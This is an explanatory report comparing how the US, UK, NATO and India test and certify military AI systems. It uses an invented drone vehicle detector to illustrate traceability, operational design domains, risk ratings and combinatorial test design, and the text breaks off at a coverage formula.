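# What Defense Ministries Test Before They Call an AI System Trustworthy

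## What it means to certify a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from personnel administration to automatic target recognition. The ministries that buy these systems make much the same promises about all of them: that they are reliable, robust, explainable, fair and under human control. Officials at the US Department of Defense counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War; "the Pentagon" covers both names.) Its flagship project, Maven, began in 2017 and detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can turn quickly to whatever looks abnormal.

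Assurance and certification are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Assurance is the work of building and checking the argument and evidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Jon Elliott, who led testing at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), summarized it in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence."

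Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body that a system meets a stated standard, as when an aviation regulator finds that a new airliner satisfies published airworthiness rules. Most military approvals of AI are not based on a common standard of this kind. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) contains no scale of dependability. Each project must define its own performance targets, and the people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence justifies relying on the system as much as they intend to. An official who approves a system on that basis may be making a sound decision to accept a risk, but is not certifying that the system meets a common standard.

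NATO uses the word "certification" for a standard that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) is responsible for writing. NATO calls it a "process standard", which normally governs how people build and manage a system rather than how well the finished system performs. A team could in principle follow every step and still deliver a system that misses half of what it should find.

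### An invented vehicle detector

Suppose an army buys a camera-based detector that finds military vehicles from a drone. The system is invented, and so are all its numbers.

A small drone with a daylight video camera flies between 100 and 300 meters above the ground. It carries a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, or weights, a computer has adjusted to fit 40,000 aerial photographs in which people marked the vehicles by hand. For each video frame, the network outputs boxes around possible military vehicles, each with a label (tank, armored carrier or truck) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Boxes that score above a chosen threshold appear on a tablet, and a soldier on the ground decides whether to report the sighting. The detector does not control any weapons. The army intends to use it in daylight over temperate farmland and woodland, with no snow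 and at most light rain.

Maven does a related job on a far larger scale. JSP 936 would apply to a British version of the detector, since the UK Ministry of Defence lists object detection software for surveillance as an example of what the directive covers.

### Why requirements get lost in a trained model

Engineers have traditionally built confidence in critical software by documenting how each layer of requirements, code and checks connects to the others. They start with the requirements for the whole system. From these they derive high-level software requirements, which set out what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which set out how it will do it. The code and the checks on the code follow. Engineers can trace the links between layers in both directions.

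An aircraft's fuel warning system, for example, must alert the pilot before the fuel runs out. The software must therefore show a warning when less than 200 kilograms remain, which means it must read the sensor every second and compare the reading with 200. A programmer writes a line of code that does this. A reviewer can trace the requirement down to that line, or trace the line back to the requirement, and can easily spot code that serves no requirement or a requirement that no code implements.

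The same exercise fails on the vehicle detector. The top layers are easy to write. The system must tell the soldier about military vehicles in the search area, so the software must put a box around at least 90 percent of those in view. The next layer should specify how the software tells a tank from a barn, but nobody writes it. Instead, the developer picks a network design and collects photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of weights until the boxes match the markings on the photographs. A reviewer who opens the finished model finds a very long list of numbers, none of which is by itself a rule for recognizing turrets.

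The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that in AI, and particularly in machine learning, traceability in both directions "is often lost" at the low-level stage, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software has met the system's requirements. This loss affects only the learned part of the system. Ordinary code in the detector, such as the routine that turns a box on the screen into a map position, can still be traced, and the ministry recommends keeping it traceable. For behavior that comes from training, project teams must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement.

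The photographs replace the low-level specification, so a reviewer has to examine them instead. If none of the 40,000 shows a truck under a camouflage net, the detector has, in effect, no specification for trucks under nets, even if the contract requires it to detect them.

Besides lost traceability, the ministry lists imprecise requirements, excessive complexity, unpredictable individual outputs and behavior that adapts over time. It calls the combined effect of these problems "assurance risk", meaning the risk that comes from the assurance process itself. Under the ministry's rules, projects must not adopt AI where these problems present too much risk.

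Where the risk is tolerable, the ministry accepts a less strict argument than it would for traditional software. In some systems, a number of wrong outputs is tolerable if the overall result is acceptable. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, a project may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. For the detector, the comparison would be with a soldier watching the same video unaided. That comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a detector that misses as many vehicles as the soldier may well miss different ones, and an enemy can learn which vehicles it misses.

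### Testing behavior, and where testing runs out

When no one can trace how a system reached a decision, confidence in it has to come mainly from observing what it does. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining a trained network's individual decisions in human terms can be difficult or impossible. It argues that people can still learn the overall level of risk by testing, and can judge from that whether the system is worth using. This is a statistical claim about how often, for example, a detector fails over many frames, and it does not explain why the detector failed on a particular frame.

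Statistical claims about a system's performance are limited by the test sample, which is always small. Elliott warned in 2022 that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which a military AI system will operate, and that generalizing from the results is difficult. For the detector, four kinds of ground, five states of light and weather, five flying heights, three vehicle types, eight viewing angles and three degrees of camouflage make 7,200 combinations. Thirty pictures of each would come to 216,000, more than five times the size of the training set, and would still leave out conditions such as vehicles parked side by side or mud on the lens.

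Conventional software also has many possible inputs, but testers can use the code to narrow down which ones to test. The code for the fuel warning shows that the only boundary is at 200 kilograms, so they test values just above and below it and can reasonably trust the rest. A trained network has no such visible boundaries. It may find a truck in two nearly identical photographs and miss the same truck in a third that, to a person, looks like something between the two.

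Engineers therefore limit the claim to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which an AI system is meant to work. For the detector, these include daylight, farmland and woodland, and the range of heights. The UK ministry requires teams to show that the system performs across the domain, including at its edges, and behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. Once the system is in service, somebody must monitor whether its surroundings still match the domain. These steps do not guarantee correct results, and the ministry warns that AI may make errors even inside its domain.

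The domain matters most when a ministry buys a system designed for civilians. If the detector had been built to count cars for a highway agency, for example, it would not have needed to find vehicles deliberately hidden under nets or trees. The ministry calls this kind of gap between civil and military conditions the "military delta". For robotic and autonomous systems, it requires teams to identify the gap and test for any drop in performance.

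### The order of events in a program

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation is checking that it meets its users' needs. The UK Ministry of Defence sums these up with two questions engineers have long used, "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" The detector could pass verification but fail validation. Suppose it finds 92 percent of the vehicles in view, against a requirement of 90 percent, but also mistakenly marks a tractor or a hay bale every minute or so. It passes verification because no requirement limits false alarms, but it fails validation because the false alarms have led the soldier to stop looking at the tablet.

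Testers can do verification or validation at several points in a program. American practice divides testing into two periods. During developmental testing, the builder or the program office tests the system as it is being built, to find faults and check it against its specifications. During operational testing, typical military users operate the complete system in realistic conditions.

The detector would go through roughly these stages. The project team writes the requirements, sets the operational design domain and decides how it will demonstrate each requirement. Developers collect photographs and train the network. In developmental testing, they run it on pictures kept out of training, and later on video from a drone circling a few parked vehicles at a test range. Most of this is verification. In operational testing, an infantry platoon that is no more rested than usual uses the drone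 and tablet to search a wood where other soldiers have hidden their vehicles. This is mainly validation, because the test also covers the radio, the training course and the soldiers' patience. An official with the proper authority then decides whether the detector enters service, and monitoring begins if it does.

With learned software, the sequence tends to repeat. The army will want to retrain the detector when new vehicles appear, and training on new data can make the network worse at what it previously did well, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The UK ministry therefore requires teams to test old behavior as well as new after each update. Elliott proposed a similar approach for the period before a system enters service, with smaller, more frequent tests in varied settings leading up to the formal operational test, instead of one large trial at the end.

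### Who issued the four frameworks, and whom they bind

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. The toolkit is a voluntary online set of assessments and tools for applying the department's AI ethical principles. Binding test rules come from other sources, including the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office reports its results to Congress.

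The UK Ministry of Defence published the directive JSP 936 in November 2024. Ministry staff have to follow each "must" in it, while each "should" is recommended practice. In a cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. It asks teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

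NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) in October 2022 (NATO, 2022). The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023), but in November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as in development. Once the board issues it, NATO's own bodies will have to comply, while member states can choose whether to adopt it.

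India's Chief of Defence Staff and the head of its Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for the armed forces on October 17, 2024. The announcement, reprinted by DRDO (2024), mentions no penalty for ignoring the framework. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an Indian air power think tank, Gowri (2025) finds that India's defense AI governance as a whole lacks explicit, enforceable mechanisms and relies on each organization's internal practices.

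### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a military AI system is reliable, fair, or under human control falls into three grades. The weakest is a binding rule that the system must be tested, the next is a test on stored photographs, and the strongest is a test in real conditions, such as in a wood.

The strongest level of evidence is *tested in realistic operations*, meaning typical users worked with the complete system in realistic conditions and somebody measured the property. Next is *tested only in development*, where the builder or the program office took the measurements, usually on selected data or a partial system. The weakest is *supported only by documents*, which covers policies, plans, questionnaires and signed statements with no measurement behind them. The periodic self-assessments that NATO expects from its project leads belong here unless test results accompany them. So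 does a statement by Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, who told the United Nations in October 2026 that India "has developed a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence". IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reported the statement without any test results.

A grade applies to one property of a system, never to the whole system. For example, a field trial with a platoon in a wood may produce good operational evidence of how many vehicles a detector finds. But the only evidence that the detector resists deliberate deception may come from a laboratory, and the only evidence that soldiers can override it may be a paragraph in the manual.

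A field trial ranks above a laboratory test as evidence, but it doesn't always provide more information. A week in a wood might produce sixty encounters with vehicles, all in the same weather, while a developer can test the system on tens of thousands of images overnight and vary the weather in them. Field trials rank higher because they reveal failures that no one thought to test for with the images. The UK Ministry of Defence guards against too much faith in laboratory results by requiring teams that demonstrate performance anywhere other than on the final operational system to analyze and mitigate the differences.

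Armed forces classify many test results, so all three grades can reflect only what is public. For NATO and India, the public record often contains no test results, which does not prove that nobody ran a test.

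## How the four frameworks turn principles into requirements

All four frameworks start from a short list of principles, and the lists have much in common. The US Department of Defense adopted five AI ethical principles in February 2020. NATO agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021, the UK Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022, and India launched ETAI with five in 2024.

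| Subject of the principle | US | UK | NATO | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works as it should | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability and robustness; safety and security |
| Whether people understand it | Traceable | Understanding | Explainability and traceability | Transparency |
| Unwanted bias | Equitable | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation | Fairness |
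| Who answers for it and who can stop it | Responsible; governable | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability; governability | none |
| Effects on people | none | Human-centricity | none | none |
| The law | none | none | Lawfulness | none |
| Privacy | none | none | none | Privacy |

Most of the differences are in arrangement. The UK deals with the law alongside its principles instead of making it one of them, and it counts security as part of reliability, while India gives security its own heading. None of India's five headings is about human control or human responsibility, which may be a more substantive difference, though the framework's full text may cover both.

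A system can fail a principle such as "reliable" only after someone decides what to measure and which results are unacceptable. The frameworks differ most in whether they require anyone to make those decisions and, if so, whom.

### The American questionnaire, step by step

The US Responsible AI Toolkit centers on a long questionnaire called the SHIELD assessment. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* lists the six activities that form the acronym: Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, Improve and Innovate, Evaluate Progress, Log for Traceability, and Detect via Continuous Monitoring. CDAO has tagged every question with the project roles it concerns, so a program manager and a data scientist can each filter out questions that don't apply to them.

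Suppose the team behind the invented vehicle detector decides to use it. The team first collects the laws, policies and ethical rules that apply, and works out whom the detector could harm. It then writes Statements of Concern, a list of risks and opportunities to track for the rest of the project. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a statement can be as short as a sentence or two, with an estimate of how likely the risk or opportunity is and what impact it would have. One statement might be that the network mistakes farm machinery for armored vehicles, so that a soldier reports a farmer as an enemy. The team gives the concern a priority and proposes a remedy, such as adding photographs of tractors to the training set.

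The most important step is "Hone Operationalizations", in which the team decides how it will judge whether it has dealt with each concern. CDAO asks whether every requirement and remedy has a method of assessment, with benchmarks for success and failure. It also asks which kind of error the team would rather avoid. A lower confidence threshold will help the detector catch more tanks, but it will also mistake more tractors for tanks. The team can complete the form by accepting two false alarms an hour over farmland or by accepting twenty.

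The same part of the questionnaire includes a more basic question about whether AI suits the task and would achieve something an ordinary tool could not. Other questions cover bias in the data and how the team will measure users' understanding of the system. A team that took these questions seriously would probably discover problems early. But many of the questions at this stage are about how the team will measure something, and a team can answer those with only a plan.

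The team then applies its remedies (Improve and Innovate) and tests the result (Evaluate Progress). CDAO's test questions are fairly thorough about the kinds of testing to consider. They cover testing components separately and together, and they list natural disturbances of the input, deliberate attacks, gradual changes in the data, poisoned training data and human error. However, they include no sample size or pass mark.

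CDAO's only question about operational testing is whether the team has tested the system in an operational context and on the hardware it will run on. The team could answer "yes" if a platoon had used the drone in a wood for a week. It could arguably do the same if two of the developer's engineers had flown the drone over a training area for an afternoon, because the question does not mention typical military users. The next question, whether user training succeeded, concerns the soldiers more directly, but CDAO again leaves the team to decide what success means.

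Logging means keeping documentation up to date, including the data card and model card, which are short standard descriptions of a data set and a model. Teams also set up a way to report incidents. The last activity, continuous monitoring, means watching for declines in performance and for new technology that could improve the system.

At the end, CDAO lets the team export its answers as a PDF or as a JSON file, which other software can read. If the answers describe good test results, the evidence is as strong as the tests behind it. Without such results, the export belongs in the weakest grade of evidence because it consists only of documents.

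### Gates without fixed thresholds

CDAO labels some of the questions "GATE" and recommends that teams deal with these before moving to the next stage of development. It leaves the project team to set any metric or threshold a gate needs, reasoning that the team's members know their own field best.

It is reasonable to let each team set its own thresholds. A false-alarm rate that a soldier with a tablet can tolerate would be unacceptable in a system that fires at what it detects, and no central office could set one sensible limit for all 378 of the department's known uses of AI. The drawback is that the people who want to pass a gate also decide how hard it is to pass. CDAO evidently saw this problem, because it promised that later versions would include benchmarks and test metrics for common models and uses, along with a tool for recording who is accountable for each gate. With a shared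 benchmark for object detectors, the team would at least have to explain why it had chosen twenty false alarms when similar projects had chosen two.

### The DAGR risk guide and the list of tools

Teams rank their concerns using a second document, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR). Johnson and Hanna's (2024) slides on the guide, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, describe risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, and add that when AI systems are connected, the risk depends on how heavily each relies on the others. If an automatic route planner gets all its information about enemy vehicles from the detector, a missed tank also leads to a bad route. The same miss matters less if the planner also has radar reports.

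DAGR comes with two checklists. One, STOPES, covers the social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors that can give rise to harm. The other, DISARM, covers data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation, and CDAO suggests that teams use it to rank their risks. The detector's shortage of photographs of trucks under camouflage nets would be a data risk.

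The weakness lies in the inputs, because teams can evaluate risks in numbers or in words. One team might fly a hundred trial sorties, count those in which the detector reported a tractor as a tank, and enter that rate as the likelihood. Another might agree on "unlikely" in a meeting, which also counts as evaluating the risk even though the team measured nothing.

SHIELD also directs users to a list of about 70 tools, mostly open-source software, which is the part of the toolkit closest to measurement. CDAO gives the example of a team working on object detection and tracking that is trying to satisfy the "governable" principle. That principle partly requires a system to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The toolkit would direct the team to software that estimates how competent the model is to judge a particular case. One method, uncertainty quantification, estimates how far to trust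 each output. Another, out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that differ from the model's training data. If snow fell on the detector's farmland, this kind of software could warn the soldier that the network's training data included no such scenes.

The warning about snow addresses only one part of the "Governable" principle, which also requires that people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* includes tools as examples without endorsing them, so a team can't use it to determine which software is good enough. Staff must put each tool through the normal approval process before using it. According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, many of the open-source tools were due to be replaced by software made for the department.

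### A voluntary route to a binding principle

The toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own, but projects can use their SHIELD answers to help meet a binding requirement. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires projects to demonstrate that they have plans for staying consistent with the AI ethical principles. Johnson and Hanna hoped to use the directive as a "pathfinder" for adding the same requirement to other policies, although the requirement is only to have plans.

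In *Responsible AI*, a page that introduces its program, CDAO makes the much stronger promise that it does not develop or deploy AI unless the system is aligned with the principles. It uses the toolkit to put those principles into practice. It is hard to see how a voluntary questionnaire could support so absolute a promise, and the little evidence available suggests that CDAO does not always keep it.

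Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, six priorities for applying the principles that were set in a 2021 memorandum. Four also said that their offices had not identified operational risks, which is roughly the first step of SHIELD. GAO warns that the ten selected cases cannot represent all 378. They do show that a project can make some progress without requirements that match the tenets or without identifying operational risks.

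Access is another obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps respondent told GAO the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna had listed versions for classified ("high-side") networks among the work still to do. Projects that handle targets and intelligence often run on those networks, so the toolkit may have been hardest to access for some of the teams with the most reason to use it.

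### What "Responsible AI" has meant since January 2026

GAO describes the older meaning of Responsible AI, which was the department's approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with the five ethical principles to make systems more trustworthy. The department also expected this approach to save time because people would adopt systems sooner if they trusted them.

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. One section has the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Under this section, the models that the department buys must be free from ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is the supplier's list of forbidden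 uses, which might include helping to select targets.

The memorandum gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary procurement criterion. It gave the acquisition office 180 days to put a standard clause permitting "any lawful use" into the department's contracts for AI services.

GAO says the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI is to use models without such constraints. That is a generous word, because the subject has changed. Responsibility used to be about how well the department understood, tested and controlled its own systems, while the new section is about what a supplier may build into a model or forbid its customers to do. A ministry has good reason to care about such limits, since a commander who relies on a model in wartime doesn't want to find that the supplier objects to the operation. But this is mainly a question about contracts, and the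 answer provides no evidence of reliability, since the vehicle detector could satisfy both rules on the day it left the developer and still miss every truck under a net.

The memorandum mentions neither the five ethical principles nor the toolkit, and it does not repeal the principles. But it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which opens everything built on the principles to revision.

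The strategy requires CDAO to track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Only the measure of mission effects could capture reliability, depending on how CDAO defines it. Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment".

The memorandum's list of areas with blockers includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". It deals with Responsible AI separately, although Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the department had to remove. For the assurance of military AI, the inclusion of testing and certification may matter more than the inclusion of Responsible AI would have. A new board can waive requirements that do not come from statute.

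### The state of the toolkit

CDAO was still presenting the toolkit as a live product in September 2025. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), a set of slides by the chief of Responsible AI, shows a working web application with the SHIELD assessment at its center, and a new portal where teams can share tools and documents. It also lists dashboard improvements, versions for particular uses and links to other standards. The 2025 slides call the filter for the most essential questions the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit", where the 2024 slides called it "GATE". They mention neither DAGR nor the benchmarks for common uses that CDAO had promised.

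The work also had funding. Budget text reproduced by HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks government spending, includes plans to pilot the toolkit and run validation exercises in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. It also covers moving key capabilities to other parts of CDAO and to partners elsewhere in the department.

The Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to the GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization, according to Bot Mutiny. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a separate toolkit for generative AI. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks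 in the department's 2022 implementation plan were incomplete, according to CDAO's records.

There is no public record that the toolkit has been withdrawn, or that it has been updated since the January 2026 strategy. Most likely, it is still in place but has very few people maintaining it. For a project team, this matters most where CDAO left work for a later version, above all on the benchmarks.

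### What British project teams must do

The UK's JSP 936 covers much of the same ground as the toolkit, but it is mandatory for most British project teams. How binding each principle is depends a good deal on whether the Ministry of Defence uses a compulsory "must" or an advisory "should" for it.

| Principle | Compulsory | Recommended | Is measurement compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the system affects and assess the impact on each group | Consider health, physical safety, access to food and other factors | No |
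| Responsibility | State who is accountable and where people are involved, for every agreed use | Appoint an ethics manager and arrange independent ethics assurance on large or risky projects | No |
| Understanding | Work out how much each group needs to understand | Build in ways to provide that understanding | No |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Analyze data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias; monitor and reduce likely harms; foster a culture in which people of any rank can raise problems | None | Analysis, but no set metric |
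| Reliability | Set performance targets and demonstrate that the system meets them | Reduce the openings for an attack | Yes |

Reliability is the only one of the five where a team plainly cannot comply without a measured result. In the case of understanding, the detector's team must find out what the soldier, the maintainer and the commander each need to know. The screen that would tell the soldier how uncertain the network is falls under "should". A team could therefore meet its compulsory duties with a careful analysis of the soldier's needs and a tablet that does not meet them. It would be ignoring recommended practice, and in principle the risk owner ought to notice. (How to set the targets, choose the data and test unexpected inputs are subjects with compulsory rules of their own.)

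Teams must also assess the impact of every mode a system can operate in. If a later version of the detector could report sightings without waiting for the soldier, the team would have to assess that mode separately, because it removes the person who might have recognized the tractor.

Older British software rules still apply alongside the directive. The main one, Defence Standard 00-055, covers the safety of programmable parts of defense systems. It addresses machine learning but not yet other kinds of AI, so teams building those may have to work out additional safety requirements themselves.

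The directive excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools when their output carries little risk. Older AI already in service "should" comply as far as possible. A team that cannot meet a requirement because of the nature of AI may tailor the rules if it assesses and manages the added risk.

### The British ethical risk rating

The British Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk rating for every use of AI, and the rating determines who has to approve the use. The team considers impact and likelihood together to rate the risk at one of five levels. It does this at the start of the project and again whenever a material change alters the risk.

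- Critical or severe: the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases.
- Major: oversight for the whole of defense, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments.
- Moderate or minor: oversight within the "Top Level Budget" organization concerned, one of the large divisions of the ministry, which can delegate the decision further down.

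The rating can override the usual financial thresholds. Cheap software that recommends which soldiers to dismiss could need more senior approval than expensive software that schedules truck repairs. The ministry's AI policy unit also gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and to novel or contentious uses.

The weak point is that the rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". In the example of the farmer on the tractor, the team might rate the danger of a false report as major if there were no safeguards. But the soldier is supposed to check the video before reporting, and if the soldier always does, the danger drops to moderate and the decision stays within the army. Only a trial can show whether tired soldiers really do check, and the team may assign its rating long before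 any trial. An optimistic assumption about a safeguard can therefore lower both the rating and the rank of the person who reviews it.

The ministry has some protection against this. Its leaders must keep evidence for their risk decisions and take advice from qualified people, and teams must manage risk throughout the system's life. A trial in which soldiers stopped looking at the video would be a reason to rate the risk again. Each division must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who is accountable for the division's AI assurance and must ensure that teams identify and manage any trade-off between ethical risk and military need.

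### The missing second half of JSP 936

The ministry has published only Part 1 of the directive. Part 2, which it planned to write during 2024, is meant to contain the guidance on applying the directive, including the framework for the ethical risk assessment and the details of the RAISO's role. Without it, an outsider can see that there are five levels of risk but not what makes a risk severe instead of major, which determines whether it goes to the top civil servant or a committee.

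By November 2024 the ministry had given staff preliminary versions of several documents, including a model card template, a framework for managing ethical risk, sets of assurance questions and a collection of case studies. It intended to try these out on live projects before turning them into Part 2. The question sets follow the stages of a system's life, much as SHIELD does. An AI Practitioner's Handbook came out in 2026.

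This is why the cover note calls the directive an "aiming point". The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026. Until the ministry completes its tools, a "must" in the directive can require teams to do something that still lacks complete instructions.

The cover note also explains that the ministry does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It expects that nearly any concept could comply if the team followed the process and made suitable changes. Because the directive rules out so little in advance, the quality of the process and of the evidence matters even more. A US team and a British team would both have to set their own target for the detector's false alarms, and the British team must then demonstrate that the system meets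 it.

### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO's principle of reliability resembles the American one, with a promise to test the safety, security and robustness of AI within its defined uses and throughout its life. Unlike the American principle, it also mentions certification through NATO or national procedures. NATO's review board, DARB, was supposed to supply the NATO procedures. When the board began work, the alliance said the standard would turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

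By November 2024, NATO's certification standard was almost a year overdue. Neither its text nor any record of a system NATO has certified against it appears to be public. NATO may have finished the standard since then and be using it internally.

By February 2024, according to Johnson and Hanna, CDAO had developed a version of its toolkit for NATO, which could shorten the board's work. If the board adopted the approach as well as the software, a NATO project would answer questions and choose its own thresholds, as American projects do. That would fit the alliance's description of the future standard as a process standard, and the self-assessments it expects from project leads. But it would be an odd basis for certification, because two projects could hold the same certificate after meeting very different thresholds.

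NATO's July 2024 revision of its AI strategy calls for an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would draw on test centers affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defense start-ups. This network could be valuable to smaller members that have no test range suitable for drones or robots. The detector's developer could test there, but the range staff would still need to know what counts as a pass.

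### India's five headings

The Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory that works mainly on cryptology, developed ETAI. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. At the launch, DRDO presented the framework together with guidelines for the armed forces, describing the framework as a structured way for developers to build trustworthy AI and for evaluators to assess it.

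Project teams mainly use SHIELD to assess their own work. ETAI mentions evaluators, and if they are separate from the project team and have criteria to apply, ETAI may be closer to an examination than the American toolkit is. This can't be confirmed from public sources, because neither ETAI's full text nor any test criteria appear to be available. It is also unclear whether evaluators work independently of developers, or whether anyone can stop a project that does badly.

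Two years after the launch, little more was public, although an Indian member of parliament had by then cited the framework at the United Nations. A company offering the vehicle detector to the Indian Army could learn from public sources that the system should be robust, but not how many trucks under nets it may miss.

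## Choosing the conditions and data for a test

A team that has set a limit on missed vehicles still has to choose the vehicles, locations and weather for the test. These choices can determine the result. If nine in ten test photographs show tanks on open grass in sunshine, even a poor detector will score well.

Testers start with the operational design domain. The invented vehicle detector, for example, has to work in daylight over temperate farmland and woodland. That description is too general to test directly, so testers have to turn it into a list of particular scenes to photograph.

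### From a domain to a list of scenes

The team begins by listing factors, the features of a scene that might change how well the detector works. It then picks a few levels for each factor:

- Weather: clear, overcast, haze or light rain.
- Sensor (height of the camera): 100, 170, 230 or 300 meters.
- Terrain: open field, hedgerow, woodland edge or farmyard.
- Target: tank, armored carrier, cargo truck or fuel truck.
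- Enemy action: none, camouflage net, cut branches or smoke.

This short list depends on several judgments. Height varies continuously, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that testers who use this method must reduce such factors to a finite set of values. The four heights include both ends of the permitted range but leave the detector untested at 200 meters. "Haze" could mean visibility of five kilometers or one kilometer.

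The team must also decide which combinations of conditions belong to the domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, the allowed combinations of altitude and speed. On a graph, the envelope is an irregular hexagon, so a speed that is safe at one altitude may be dangerous at another. The army might likewise permit the detector in haze at 100 meters but not at 300. For simplicity, this example assumes that the army permits every combination.

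Five factors with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Staging them all at four scenes a day would take 256 days, provided the weather was suitable each day.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing can shorten the list. Software engineers use it for programs with many settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the example of a program that must run on Windows or Linux, on an Intel or AMD processor, and with either of two internet protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of settings.

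Records of past failures support testing combinations of only two values, or slightly more. In one web server, about 40 percent of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30 percent from two values together. Some faults in other programs appeared only when as many as six values coincided, but Kuhn and colleagues knew of none that required seven. These were failures of ordinary software, and a trained network may not follow the same pattern.

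For the detector, there are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors, and 16 pairs of levels for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. Any one scene contains 10 of them. Sixteen scenes can therefore cover all 160 only if they never repeat a pair, and this set manages it:

| Scene | Weather | Terrain | Height (m) | Target | Enemy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Open field | 100 | Tank | None |
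| 2 | Clear | Hedgerow | 170 | Cargo truck | Smoke |
| 3 | Clear | Woodland edge | 230 | Fuel truck | Net |
| 4 | Clear | Farmyard | 300 | Armored carrier | Branches |
| 5 | Overcast | Open field | 170 | Armored carrier | Net |
| 6 | Overcast | Hedgerow | 100 | Fuel truck | Branches |
| 7 | Overcast | Woodland edge | 300 | Cargo truck | None |
| 8 | Overcast | Farmyard | 230 | Tank | Smoke |
| 9 | Haze | Open field | 230 | Cargo truck | Branches |
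| 10 | Haze | Hedgerow | 300 | Tank | Net |
| 11 | Haze | Woodland edge | 100 | Armored carrier | Smoke |
| 12 | Haze | Farmyard | 170 | Fuel truck | None |
| 13 | Light rain | Open field | 300 | Fuel truck | Smoke |
| 14 | Light rain | Hedgerow | 230 | Armored carrier | None |
| 15 | Light rain | Woodland edge | 170 | Tank | Branches |
| 16 | Light rain | Farmyard | 100 | Cargo truck | Net |

The army's test now takes four days instead of 256, but it leaves out some combinations of conditions. For example, no scene shows the cargo truck under a net at the edge of a wood. Scene 16 shows the truck under a net, scene 7 shows it at a woodland edge, and scene 3 shows a different truck under a net at a woodland edge. If the detector misses the cargo truck only when the net blends into the trees behind it, these tests will not reveal the fault.

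*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as a fraction:

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

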